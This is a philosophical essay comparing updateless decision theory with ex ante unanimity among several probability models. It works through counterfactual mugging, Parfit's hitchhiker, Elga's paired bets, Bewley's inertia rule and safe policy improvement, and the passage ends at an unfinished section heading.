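# Updateless policy selection and advance agreement among several models: do they share the same commitment problems?

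## What does it mean to choose a policy in advance?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. In the textbook case, the agent uses its current evidence to work out how likely each outcome is, then takes the action that looks best given those probabilities. Some theorists think the agent should instead choose a complete plan from the standpoint it had before the evidence came in, then do whatever that plan prescribes for the evidence it receives.

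Two procedures for choosing a policy in advance differ in how they treat uncertainty. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, selects the plan with the best average result under a single assignment of probabilities. Ex ante ("beforehand") unanimity starts from several different assignments and adopts a plan only if it beats a fallback under every one of them. Either procedure can require an agent to do something that looks bad by the time it has to act, which raises the usual worries about commitment: the agent may commit while it knows too little, a rival may profit by committing first, or the plan may leave out a possibility that nobody had thought of. Do the two procedures share these problems, or are they only superficially similar?

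### Actions and policies

An action is one thing an agent does at one point, while a policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Suppose someone will hear a forecast of "rain" or "dry" in the morning and then either carry an umbrella or leave it at home. They have two possible actions but four possible policies: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, carry it only if the forecast is "rain", or carry it only if the forecast is "dry".

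An agent with k possible actions and n possible observations has kⁿ policies, because it can choose an action for each observation separately. With two actions and ten possible forecasts, that makes 1,024 policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, calls a policy an input-output mapping.

A policy also covers observations that never arrive. Someone who hears "dry" had also planned what to do on hearing "rain". The unused part of the plan makes no difference when the decision is whether to take an umbrella, but it can matter a great deal when another agent acts on a prediction of what the first would have done.

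### Expected utility under one prior

To compare policies, the agent needs utilities and probabilities. A utility is a number that represents how good the agent considers an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A prior is the probability distribution the agent holds before making the relevant observations.

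Suppose the forecast is "rain" on half of all days and "dry" on the other half. Rain falls on 80 percent of the days with a "rain" forecast and on 20 percent of the days with a "dry" one. Carrying the umbrella is worth 6 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains.

| Policy | After "rain" | After "dry" | Expected utility in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | carry | leave | 7 |
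| Always carry | carry | carry | 6 |
| Never carry | leave | leave | 5 |
| Defy the forecast | leave | carry | 4 |

The 7 is the average of 6 on half the days and 8 on the other half. The 8 is the expected value of leaving the umbrella after a "dry" forecast, which yields 10 with probability 0.8.

Most decision theorists would have the agent wait for the forecast, update, and then choose. Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation, replaces the probability of a proposition X with its probability given the evidence E, which is the probability of X and E together divided by the probability of E. Here, a "rain" forecast raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8, because the probability of rain together with that forecast is 0.4 and the probability of the forecast is 0.5. After hearing "rain", the agent expects 6 from carrying and 2 from leaving, so it carries. After hearing "dry", it expects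 6 from carrying and 8 from leaving, so it leaves. The best policy prescribes the same actions.

The two match because a policy's expected utility is a sum with one term per observation. Each term is the probability of that observation times the expected utility, given the observation, of the action the policy prescribes. Each term depends on only one entry of the policy, so an updating agent can choose the best action for each observation separately and still end up with the best policy overall. The economist Peter Hammond proved a stronger result about sequences of decisions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. Among agents that foresee their own later choices, only a fully Bayesian one can plan to follow any path that looks best at the start.

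So an ordinary agent makes the same choices whether it chooses in advance or later. The argument requires that the agent have a single prior and that the probability of each observation not depend on its policy.

### Several models at once

Evidence often seems too thin or too mixed to support one exact probability. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) gives the example of anti-malarial bed nets. Saving children's lives may raise the future population, or it may lower it because parents then choose to have fewer children. There are also respectable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. An agent that put a precise number on the total effect would be claiming to know more than it does.

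The alternative to a single prior is a set of models. Each model is a probability distribution over how the world, including other agents, responds to each policy. The set contains every such distribution the agent finds plausible. The models have no weights, because with weights the agent could average them into a single prior. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares them to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion about everything. When the agent gets new evidence, it updates each model separately by Bayes' rule and discards any model that had assigned the evidence zero probability.

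An agent with several models cannot simply maximise expected utility, because each option has a separate expected utility under each model. Mogensen defends, as at least plausible, a rule on which the agent prefers one option to another only when its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set. Ex ante unanimity is a similar requirement for whole policies. It compares them with a default, which is the policy the agent follows unless it has sufficient reason to change.

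### Judging, binding and intending

People use "commitment" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Choosing a policy in advance can mean judging it from an earlier standpoint, called time zero here. The agent asks how good the whole policy was given the probabilities it held before the observations. This judgement does not bind the agent, and the agent can make it later even if nobody asked the question at time zero. For example, a person can work out at noon which policy was best given what they believed that morning. The forum essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* relies on this ability to judge later to separate updateless choice from following rules. Past rules and habits may not cover a situation that no one anticipated, but an updateless agent can work out in each new situation what it would have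 been right to commit to.

An agent can bind itself to a plan if it has a device for doing so and uses it before the temptation to abandon the plan arrives. In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and then sail home, but he foresees that their song will make him want to stay, so he has his crew tie him to the mast, which is uncomfortable and humiliating. Milder devices change the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who joins a retirement scheme with a stiff penalty for withdrawals, knowing that each month some small indulgence will look better than saving.

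Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory by arguing that a disaster does not count against a decision rule if it strikes only agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) argues against this defence. If he is right, such disasters do count against a decision rule, and updateless choice is supposed to help in these cases.

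Intending to follow a policy is weaker than binding oneself to it, and can be hard to do at will. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a billionaire who offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money arrives in the morning, after which the recipient is free not to drink. The contract forbids using hypnotists, side bets or hired killers to secure the intention. Most people would gladly suffer the illness for the money, but they cannot easily form the intention because they can see that by the afternoon they will have no reason to drink. Kavka concludes that reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs.

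Some philosophers reply that a rational agent would drink. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that rationality consists in following the way of deliberating that serves the agent best, even when that means sticking to a good plan against one's current preferences. This is usually called resolute choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory objects that it is hard to see what it would mean to choose against one's preferences all things considered, and that if an agent values keeping to its plans, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes. The objection seems to have less force against an updateless agent, which has no later preference to overrule because, even after its observations arrive, it ranks policies by their value at time zero.

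### Why the two judgements come apart

If an agent does not have a single prior, the steps of a plan may be worth taking only in combination. In the standard example, from Elga, an agent will be offered two bets, one straight after the other, on the same toss of a coin whose bias it does not know. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. Bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

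Suppose the agent has two models, one giving heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Bet A has an expected value of −$7.50 under the first model and $12.50 under the second. These values are reversed for bet B. If the agent considers each bet as it comes and declines whenever the models disagree, it declines both and gains nothing. If it considers the policy "accept both" in advance, the models agree, because the policy is worth $5 under either one. But the disagreement returns once the agent holds bet A, because adding bet B then lowers its expected value from $12.50 to $5 under the second model.

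An agent with one prior never has this problem. Whatever probability it gives to heads, the expected values of the two bets add up to $5, so at least one is positive.

The steps that depend on each other can occur in different futures. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone takes a proposition the agent knows nothing about and a fair coin. They write whichever is true, the proposition or its negation, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. They paint the coin so that nobody can tell which side is heads, then toss it, and it lands with the proposition facing up. Before the toss, every model gave heads a probability of one half. Afterwards, a model that gave the proposition 0.9 gives heads 0.9, and a model that gave it 0.1 gives heads 0.1. This widening of opinion is called dilation.

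We can add to White's story a bet, available after the toss, that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before the toss, the policy of accepting the bet whichever side shows has an expected value of $2.50 under every model. After the toss, accepting is worth $12.50 under one model and −$7.50 under the other. If the coin had landed the other way, these values would have been swapped. Each model therefore expects a loss in one future but a larger gain in the other, and an agent that considers only the future it is in cannot take this into account.

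Conflicts of value can produce much the same trap without any probabilities. The philosopher John Broome discusses Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son, and supposes that obedience and the son's life are too different to rank. Setting out for the mountain and turning back at its foot are then each defensible on their own. But doing both is plainly worse than staying at home, because the journey has already damaged the son's trust.

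The other assumption was that an observation's probability does not depend on the agent's policy. This fails when another agent responds to the policy. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a story named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying of thirst in a desert and will take them to the city only if he predicts that they will pay him $1,000 on arrival. The driver is a predictor, an agent that forecasts another's policy and acts on the forecast. Once in the city, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying, but when choosing a policy in advance they have a reason to pay, because the driver will leave them in the desert if he predicts that they won't.

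Suppose the rescue is worth $100,000 to the hitchhiker, and the driver predicts correctly with the same probability r whichever policy the hitchhiker has. A policy of paying is worth $99,000 times r. A policy of refusing is worth $100,000 times (1 − r), because refusers get a lift only when the driver makes a mistake. Paying is better once r exceeds about 0.503, which is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Even a hitchhiker with a single model and a definite prior can therefore prefer paying in the desert but refusing at the cash machine. Hammond's result does not rule out this reversal, because in an ordinary decision tree the probabilities of chance events do not depend on the agent's plans, as they do here.

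Blackmail is the opposite case. If a blackmailer threatens only those he expects to pay, a policy of refusing makes a threat unlikely, so the agent benefits from a part of its plan that it will probably never carry out.

How a policy's steps combine matters most for agents with many models, while other agents' responses matter most for updateless agents. An agent with many models can gain from judging whole policies even when it faces only a coin flip and no other agent. An updateless agent with one prior has no disagreement among models to settle, and updatelessness gives it distinctive advice when someone is predicting what it will do. Both reasons can apply to the same agent, since an agent with many models may also meet a predictor, and its models may then disagree about how that predictor will respond.

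## How does updateless decision theory choose its policy?

Wei Dai designed updateless decision theory with an AI in mind. *Towards a New Decision Theory* puts the reader in the place of the AI's decision algorithm, which receives an input containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data and has to return an output. Any program that runs this algorithm, or a logically equivalent copy, on that input will get the same output. A predictor that simulates the AI is one such program. The consequences of an output therefore include the predictor's earlier forecast, even though nothing the AI does now can cause that forecast.

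### The rule

For whole policies, the rule is:

EU(π) = Σₒ P(o | π) × U(o)

π* = the policy with the highest EU(π)

Here π is a policy, o is an outcome and U(o) is its utility. P(o | π) is the probability, under the prior held at time zero, that o comes about if the agent's policy is π. When the agent observes x, it takes the action that π* prescribes for x. McAllister notes that an agent that remembers π* never needs to calculate another expected utility.

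In this procedure, an updateless agent keeps its original prior instead of updating it by Bayes' rule, and uses the observation x only to look up the action its plan prescribes.

Dai's original rule instead chose an output only for the input the agent had actually received, picking the one that was best according to the prior. Dai found a flaw and corrected it in 2010. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* calls the two versions UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1, and illustrates the flaw with a coin flip. Experimenters show the agent how the coin landed and let it choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ.

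The agent should take $20 on both sides. But a UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads has to guess what it would have done on tails. If it treats that choice as independent of its own and thinks it more than two-thirds likely to be $10, taking $10 looks better. UDT 1.1, which is the rule in the formula, compares the four policies directly. Taking $20 on both sides is worth $20, taking $10 on both sides is worth $10, and the two policies that take different amounts on each side are worth nothing.

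Theorists disagree about what "given the policy" should mean in P(o | π). An agent's policy is the output of a computation, so asking what would happen under a different policy means asking what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. Dai leaves the calculation to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and lists uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem. In simple examples, the description of the predictor fixes these probabilities, so the difficulty can be set aside.

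### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, the usual name in this literature for an honest and extremely reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if Omega predicts you would have paid on tails. Omega appears, explains all this, and tells you the coin landed tails.

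| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss | Value after learning "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. An updateless agent ranks the two policies by that column whatever Omega has told it, so it pays the $100.

Nesov rules out two simple reasons to pay. You hear about the game only after the toss, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand that would cost you $1,000 if you failed to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so paying does not help your reputation.

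Dai writes the game as a short program. On one branch, the program runs the agent's algorithm on the news that Omega wants $100. On the other, it runs a predictor of the same algorithm given the same news. The agent's answer affects the outcome on both branches, so a policy of paying $100 on tails can win the agent $10,000 on heads. Even if the predictor is imperfect, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance of the prize on heads by more than one percentage point. Each percentage point is worth $100 on average, the same amount the agent pays on tails, and the two branches are equally likely.

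Whether Omega has rigged the game against people who respond sensibly to the facts depends on which problems count as fair. Arbital, an online encyclopedia, discusses this in its entry on updateless decision theories. For an updateless agent, a fair problem is one where the payoff depends on what the agent would do given any input, including inputs that never arrive. Counterfactual mugging is fair by that standard, but it is unfair if payoffs may depend only on how the agent responds to what it actually observes.

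### Why other agents would bind themselves and then refuse

Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects, while evidential decision theory ranks them by what the agent should expect on learning that it had performed them. Both use the agent's current probabilities, so once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, both recommend refusing to pay. Paying would cause only a loss of $100. It may also be excellent evidence that Omega predicted payment, but that prediction earns the agent money only if the coin lands heads.

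Before the toss, both causal and evidential agents may want to bind themselves, but for the causal agent the timing matters. In the LessWrong entry, Omega scans the agent at some moment to build its simulation. A causal agent that can bind itself before the scan will do so, because the commitment affects what Omega finds. After the scan it refuses, even if nobody has seen the coin yet, because its choice can no longer affect the simulation. An evidential agent will bind itself at any time before it learns the result, if it believes its choice is correlated with the simulated one.

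Even for a causal agent that has heard "tails", paying has the higher expected value if the agent cares about the real agent's winnings and thinks there is more than a 1 in 101 chance that it is inside Omega's simulation. The small chance of securing $10,000 then outweighs the probable loss of $100. The usual analysis assumes that the agent doesn't suspect it is in the simulation.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent changes its mind because it has ruled out the branch on which its policy would have paid off. It values money exactly as it did before. Ordinary weakness of will has a different cause. Someone may prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, then take the $100 once the year is up, because their relative valuation of the two rewards has shifted with time. A different way of discounting the future would prevent that reversal.

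An agent that cannot bind itself may still foresee that it will refuse to pay. Philosophers call it sophisticated choice when an agent plans around its predicted later choices. A sophisticated agent never makes a plan that it will abandon, but in this game it still ends up with nothing. Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended, does better if the agent resolves to pay before the toss and then does. Nesov's agent never had the chance to resolve anything, but an updateless agent doesn't need that chance, because after the toss it can still judge the policies from time zero. If resolute choice also covers what the agent would have resolved had it considered the matter, it gives the same answer here as updateless decision theory.

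Updateless choice also changes which threats are credible. In the LessWrong entry's example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, retaliating only adds to her losses. Standard game theory therefore requires subgame perfection, which rules out equilibria that depend on threats a player would not want to carry out when the time came. Updateless decision theory drops this requirement.

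Suppose Alice loses 10 if Bob steals from her and another 30 if she retaliates. If Bob steals with probability 0.1 when her policy is to retaliate and 0.9 when it is to do nothing, her expected payoff is −4 from retaliating and −9 from doing nothing. But if Bob ignores her policy and steals with probability 0.9, her expected payoff from retaliating is −36. An updateless Alice carries out the threat only if Bob is likely enough to be deterred under her prior.

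### Does an updateless agent avoid information?

An updateless agent doesn't revise its prior, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, holds that it can still learn. On his account, learning means responding to new information as one's past self would have wanted in that situation. Critics sometimes describe the agent as refusing to learn, or as afraid of what it might find out. Yudkowsky disagrees, because on his account new information cannot make the agent depart from the plan it would have chosen earlier, so it has no need to stay ignorant.

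An example in Dai's post shows how an updateless AI's answers can depend on evidence even though it never explicitly updates. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI states the probability that the next ball will be red. A logarithmic score rewards accurate probabilities. Judged before the first draw, the best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those that remain, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A Bayesian would give the same numbers. The updateless AI reaches them by choosing the best function from histories of draws to predictions.

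In counterfactual mugging, an updating agent has a reason to avoid information. Suppose Omega lets an evidential agent decide whether to pay before it hears how the coin landed. The agent agrees to pay, and its expected gain is $4,950. If it hears the result first, it will refuse to pay on tails, and Omega will predict this and withhold the prize on heads. So, in advance, the agent should be willing to give up almost $4,950 to avoid hearing the result before it decides. The order makes no difference to an updateless agent.

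Yudkowsky allows one exception, where another agent punishes the updateless agent specifically for having learned something, though he expects the punisher to end up worse off too. His reply does not solve the harder problem that an updateless agent must use its prior to decide which observations its actions should depend on, and may decide badly. This is one way it can end up in a commitment race.

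### Does the earlier standpoint have any authority?

You might accept this arithmetic and still ask, once Omega's coin has landed tails, why you should care what looked good before the toss. You no longer hold the probabilities you held then, and you know you can't win the prize.

Hedden gives this worry a general basis in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). He argues that what you ought to believe at a given time does not depend directly on what you believed at other times. He also argues that your beliefs about your own past or future attitudes should play the same role in your reasoning as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

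One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that scans a traveller in New York, destroys her body and creates duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. To work out what the Los Angeles duplicate should believe when she gets new evidence, we only need to know what evidence she has, not whether she is the original traveller, which philosophers dispute. Hedden also argues that being rational means being sensible given your perspective, and that your perspective consists of your present mental state. He rejects conditionalisation as a requirement linking old beliefs to new ones, and would replace it with a rule about what your present evidence supports. He later softened the view a little in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, allowing that there might be rational requirements on processes such as reasoning, so long as they derive from requirements that apply at a single time.

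Hedden's 2015 paper is about belief. In *Against dynamic consistency*, the AI safety researcher Anthony DiGiovanni uses the idea to argue against updatelessness. He treats the person before the toss and the person after it as two decision-makers who share values but have different evidence. The earlier one should bind the later one if that is possible and worthwhile. Merely intending that the later one will pay does not bind anybody, just as declaring support for a social norm does not oblige others to follow it.

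DiGiovanni offers a variation on Parfit's hitchhiker. Your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless. He demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, and DiGiovanni thinks your own later self is in much the same position. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the updateless choice as "cooperating with your past self", but from DiGiovanni's point of view, that cooperation is what needs defending.

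A defender of updatelessness can answer that the agent is not obeying its past self, since time-zero value is still its own standard of choice. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) argues that the decision affects both branches of the coin toss, and that the branches keep equal weight even after you learn which one you are in. DiGiovanni replies that paying maximises money only relative to a prior the agent no longer holds, so the defence assumes its conclusion. That seems right, but his own view has the same problem, because saying that the later self should do what is best by its *current* probabilities assumes that updated probabilities are the ones that count.

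In a symmetric version of the game, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900, while one that always refuses is certain to get nothing. This seems to support updateless decision theory, since its agents end up richer. But a defender of time-slice rationality can still say that, on the side you actually see, paying loses you $100, and the prize depends on what you would have done on the other side. DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton argue that appeals to "winning" rarely decide between theories of rationality, because we first need a standard for what counts as winning.

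I think the disagreement comes down largely to what the agent cares about.

In Dai's formalism, the AI has a utility function over the histories of all the programs that might be its universe, and it keeps that function whatever input it receives. It therefore still cares about the heads branch after seeing tails, so paying Omega serves its current values. An agent that cares only about the branch it is in has no such reason to pay. Many people's values seem closer to that agent's, which may be why they find paying absurd.

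DiGiovanni concedes that convincing yourself of updatelessness in advance might be reasonable. He worries about cases this justification doesn't cover, such as when there was no earlier self who would have wanted the commitment, or when someone mistakes an intention for a binding promise.

### One prior and one time zero

The formula needs an exact prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you are about to open a box that contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

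The formula also needs a fixed time zero. If p is 0.5 and time zero is before you open the box, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475, so an updateless agent refuses. If time zero is after Omega has stepped out but before the toss, No-mega drops out of the calculation, and paying is worth $4,950 while refusing is worth nothing. If time zero is after the toss, refusing is better again.

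For an AI, a natural choice of time zero is the moment when its designers fix its prior. A person has no obvious equivalent, and the choice is even stranger for uncertainty about logic, since, as DiGiovanni points out, nobody existed in a void before knowing whether they would exist. Even after choosing time zero, the agent must assign a number to p, and its prior must already include No-mega as a possibility. Someone who can say only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.6 gets no answer from the formula, because whether paying is better than refusing depends on where p falls in that range.

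## What does it take for every plausible model to endorse a policy?

Someone who can say only that the probability of No-mega is between 0.1 and 0.6 can still reach a decision if they have a default. Suppose they refuse to pay Omega unless they have sufficient reason to pay. At a probability of 0.1, paying is worth $4,455 and refusing is worth $1,000. At 0.6, paying is worth $1,980 and refusing is worth $6,000. Paying is better in the first model and worse in the second, so they keep their default and refuse. If their default had been to pay, they would have paid given the same two models.

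### Bewley's rule and inertia

The economist Truman Bewley worked out this approach in the 1980s. He called it Knightian decision theory, after Frank Knight, who had distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. Standard theory assumes that an agent can rank any two options. Bewley dropped that assumption and kept the other usual axioms. As Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, explain, the resulting preferences correspond to one utility function and a set M of probability distributions:

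f is preferred to g if and only if EUₘ(f) > EUₘ(g) for every m in M

Here EUₘ(f) is the expected utility of option f under the distribution m. If M has a single member, this is ordinary expected utility theory. If it has more, the agent will leave many pairs of options unranked.

That leaves open what the agent should do when it has no preference. Bewley assumed that the agent stays with its current plan unless it prefers an alternative, and he called this assumption inertia. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if some proposition is true, and the agent's models give the proposition probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent will buy the ticket only for less than $10 and, if it already owns the ticket, will sell only for more than $80, so it doesn't trade at any price in between.

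*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) likens a set of models to a committee in which Bewley's rule gives each member a veto. A new member can add a veto but can't cancel anyone else's, so the enlarged committee agrees on the same comparisons or fewer.

Bewley's distributions are over states of the world that the agent's choice doesn't affect. Ex ante unanimity applies his test to whole policies, judged at time zero, and its models can also cover how a predictor responds to those policies.

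### Endorsed, best and undominated

"All the models agree on this policy" could mean that the policy beats the default under every model, that it is the best policy under every model, or that no other policy dominates it. To see the difference, suppose the box is sealed and the agent's default is to walk away. The agent can also sell the box unopened for $500, or open it with a policy of either paying Omega or refusing.

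| Policy | Value if No-mega has probability 0.1 | Value if No-mega has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk away (default) | $0 | $0 |
| Sell the box unopened | $500 | $500 |
| Open it and pay if asked | $4,455 | $1,980 |
| Open it and refuse if asked | $1,000 | $6,000 |

Every model endorses selling, paying and refusing, because all three are worth more than nothing. No policy is best under every model, because paying is best at 0.1 and refusing is best at 0.6. Of the three, only selling is dominated, because opening the box is worth more than $500 under every model, whichever policy the agent has.

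So a policy can satisfy ex ante unanimity and still be a plainly poor choice. An undominated policy can also fail to satisfy it. If opening the box cost $1,500, refusing would be worth −$500 at a probability of 0.1, so the models would no longer all endorse refusing. But refusing would remain undominated, because at a probability of 0.6 it would still be worth more than any other available policy.

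Ties complicate this slightly. Suppose an alternative does as well as the default under one model and better under all the others. The alternative dominates the default, but the first model doesn't endorse it, so ex ante unanimity, read strictly, would keep the default. Lopomo and colleagues use a version of Bewley's preferences that allows ties, and a similar change would fix this.

The larger gap is that the rule doesn't choose among endorsed policies. Computer scientists ran into this when they tried to improve a working policy using limited data. In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016), Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Marek Petrik and Yinlam Chow considered a decision-maker with a baseline policy and a range of models of how the system might respond to a new one. Their objective was to find the policy π with the largest guaranteed improvement:

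maximise over π the smallest value, across all models m, of EUₘ(π) − EUₘ(baseline)

If walking away is the baseline, the guaranteed improvement is $500 for selling, $1,980 for paying and $1,000 for refusing, so this method selects paying. The baseline always scores zero, so the method never selects a policy that does worse than the baseline under any model. It can improve on the baseline where the models are accurate and follow it elsewhere. Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow showed that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard and proposed an approximation.

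Later researchers kept the aim but changed the method. In 2019, Romain Laroche and colleagues published an algorithm that copies the baseline wherever the data contain too few examples of an action. By 2022, Ching-An Cheng and colleagues were training neural networks on recorded data against an adversary that searches for the value estimate that fits the data but makes the new policy look worst relative to the policy that produced the data.

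Picking the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement is only one way to choose among endorsed policies. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) suggests that when expected consequences do not settle a choice, an agent can turn to other considerations, such as moral constraints that do not depend on total welfare.

### Two bets on one proposition

The pair of bets on a biased coin comes from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010), where the bets are on a proposition H and the agent's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A again loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise, while bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered both bets and will learn nothing about H in between.

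| Policy | Value if H has probability 0.1 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline both (default) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accept only A | $12.50 | $2.50 | −$5 |
| Accept only B | −$7.50 | $2.50 | $10 |
| Accept both | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Bet A has a positive expected value only if the probability of H is below 0.6, and bet B only if it is above 0.4. The models' probabilities for H range from below 0.4 to above 0.6, so an agent that uses step-level unanimity, consulting its models about one bet at a time, again declines both bets. Under ex ante unanimity, the agent accepts both, because that is the only policy every model endorses. Accepting just one bet is also undominated, however.

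Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who helped develop the theory of imprecise probabilities, thought an agent could rationally decline both. Elga further concludes that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities, because he finds no acceptable rule that lets an agent have a range of probabilities but forbids it to decline both bets.

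One of the rules Elga rejects is fairly close to ex ante unanimity. Under this rule, an agent that turns down A forms a plan to accept B, then follows through. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money, in two situations. In one, she has turned down A and is now offered B. In the other, she is offered B without ever having been offered A. Her beliefs about H and the payoffs from accepting or declining B are the same in both. So, Elga argues, rationality can't require her to accept B in one situation and leave her free to decline it in the other. If Sally doesn't mind breaking plans, he sees no more reason for a rule against breaking them than for a rule against breaking mirrors.

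We can adapt this objection to ex ante unanimity. Suppose one agent accepts A as the first half of a plan to take both bets, while another receives A as a gift and its default is to keep it. Both are then offered B. Adding B would replace an uncertain bet with a sure $5, which is an improvement under some models and a loss under others. The first agent accepts B because it planned to take both bets. The second declines, even though it has the same beliefs and faces the same payoffs.

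That does seem odd. Whether it's a mistake depends on whether an agent should consider only the consequences still open to it, which is also what's disputed in counterfactual mugging. Elga assumes that an agent should. An agent that ranks policies by their value at time zero doesn't accept this assumption, so the objection won't persuade it. But it must accept that two agents in identical positions may be required to act differently because they began with different defaults.

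### A plan for giving advice

The steps of a plan can also belong to different futures, as they did in White's coin example.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can avoid sure losses by following a rule that rules out whole plans, such as Dynamic Strong Maximality. In the comments, a reader named Lukas asked whether such an agent really has as little guidance as people suppose. Lukas imagined a friend who is about to donate $1,000 to research on AI alignment. If Lukas calls the donation a good idea, the friend will give $2,000. If Lukas calls it a bad idea, the friend will give nothing. Lukas has no clue whether such donations do more good than harm, but can do some research before answering. The research is equally likely to turn up a small point in favour or a small point against, and neither would settle the matter.

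Suppose that $1,000 is worth 100 units of welfare under one model and −100 under another, and that the research will raise or lower both figures by 1.

| Policy | Value under the favourable model | Value under the unfavourable model |
|---|---|---|
| Give no advice (default) | 100 | −100 |
| Always recommend donating | 200 | −200 |
| Always recommend against | 0 | 0 |
| Recommend whatever the research supports | 101 | −99 |

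Following the research is worth 1 more than silence under each model, so both endorse it. The average donation is still $1,000, but the money moves from the case where donating looks slightly worse to the case where it looks slightly better. Once the research is done, however, the models disagree about the advice. If the result is favourable, recommending the donation adds 101 under one model and subtracts 99 under the other.

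Lukas's example complicates a claim that DiGiovanni made a few months later in *Should you go with your best guess?*. Someone who can't tell whether a pause in AI development would do more good than harm may read that 40,000 people have signed a letter supporting one, up from 34,000. This is evidence for a pause, but too weak to settle the question. DiGiovanni infers that researching only the tractable parts of such a question would be futile if the answer would still be indeterminate afterwards. That seems right for someone who judges each action separately. But in Lukas's example the evidence moves every model in the same direction, and a policy can make use of that even if the models never come to agree.

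Another participant objected that the research itself would have effects. Even if doing research and following it is clearly better than doing it and saying nothing, it might not be clearly better than doing no research. In real life, a larger donation would also have many side effects that the research had not examined. Lukas accepted that the side effects of research could change the answer.

A later commenter tried to remove this difficulty by supposing that the research is just a five-second look at the conclusion of a new report, and that any side effects cancel out. The commenter thought this exposed a contradiction, because the advice plan would be better than silence even though nobody could say whether donating was good. Another participant replied that recommending donation without the report is a different option from giving advice that depends on what the report says. The first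 can be impossible to compare with its opposite, while the second is clearly better than silence. The commenter agreed and withdrew the claim.

The probabilities of the two research results also have to be fairly precise. The thread includes a warning that the argument may fail if the models disagree about them. With the figures above, a difference of one percentage point is enough for a veto. If the favourable model puts the chance of a positive result at 0.49, following the research is worth about 1 less than silence under that model.

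One commenter had a different worry about agents that rule out dominated options and then choose among the rest on other grounds. Suppose that, on those other grounds, the agent ranks staying silent first, recommending the donation whatever the research finds second, and following the research last. Following the research dominates silence, so the agent rules silence out. It then recommends the donation whatever the research finds, although that option ranks below silence and is not clearly better than it. One of the post's authors replied that they had been thinking of cases in which the other grounds permit only options that survive the first stage, and that it isn't obvious what to do in other cases.

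Ex ante unanimity avoids this oddity if silence is the default, because an unconditional recommendation fails to beat silence under at least one model. Following the research is the only policy that can replace silence.

### Does a policy reveal what the agent believes?

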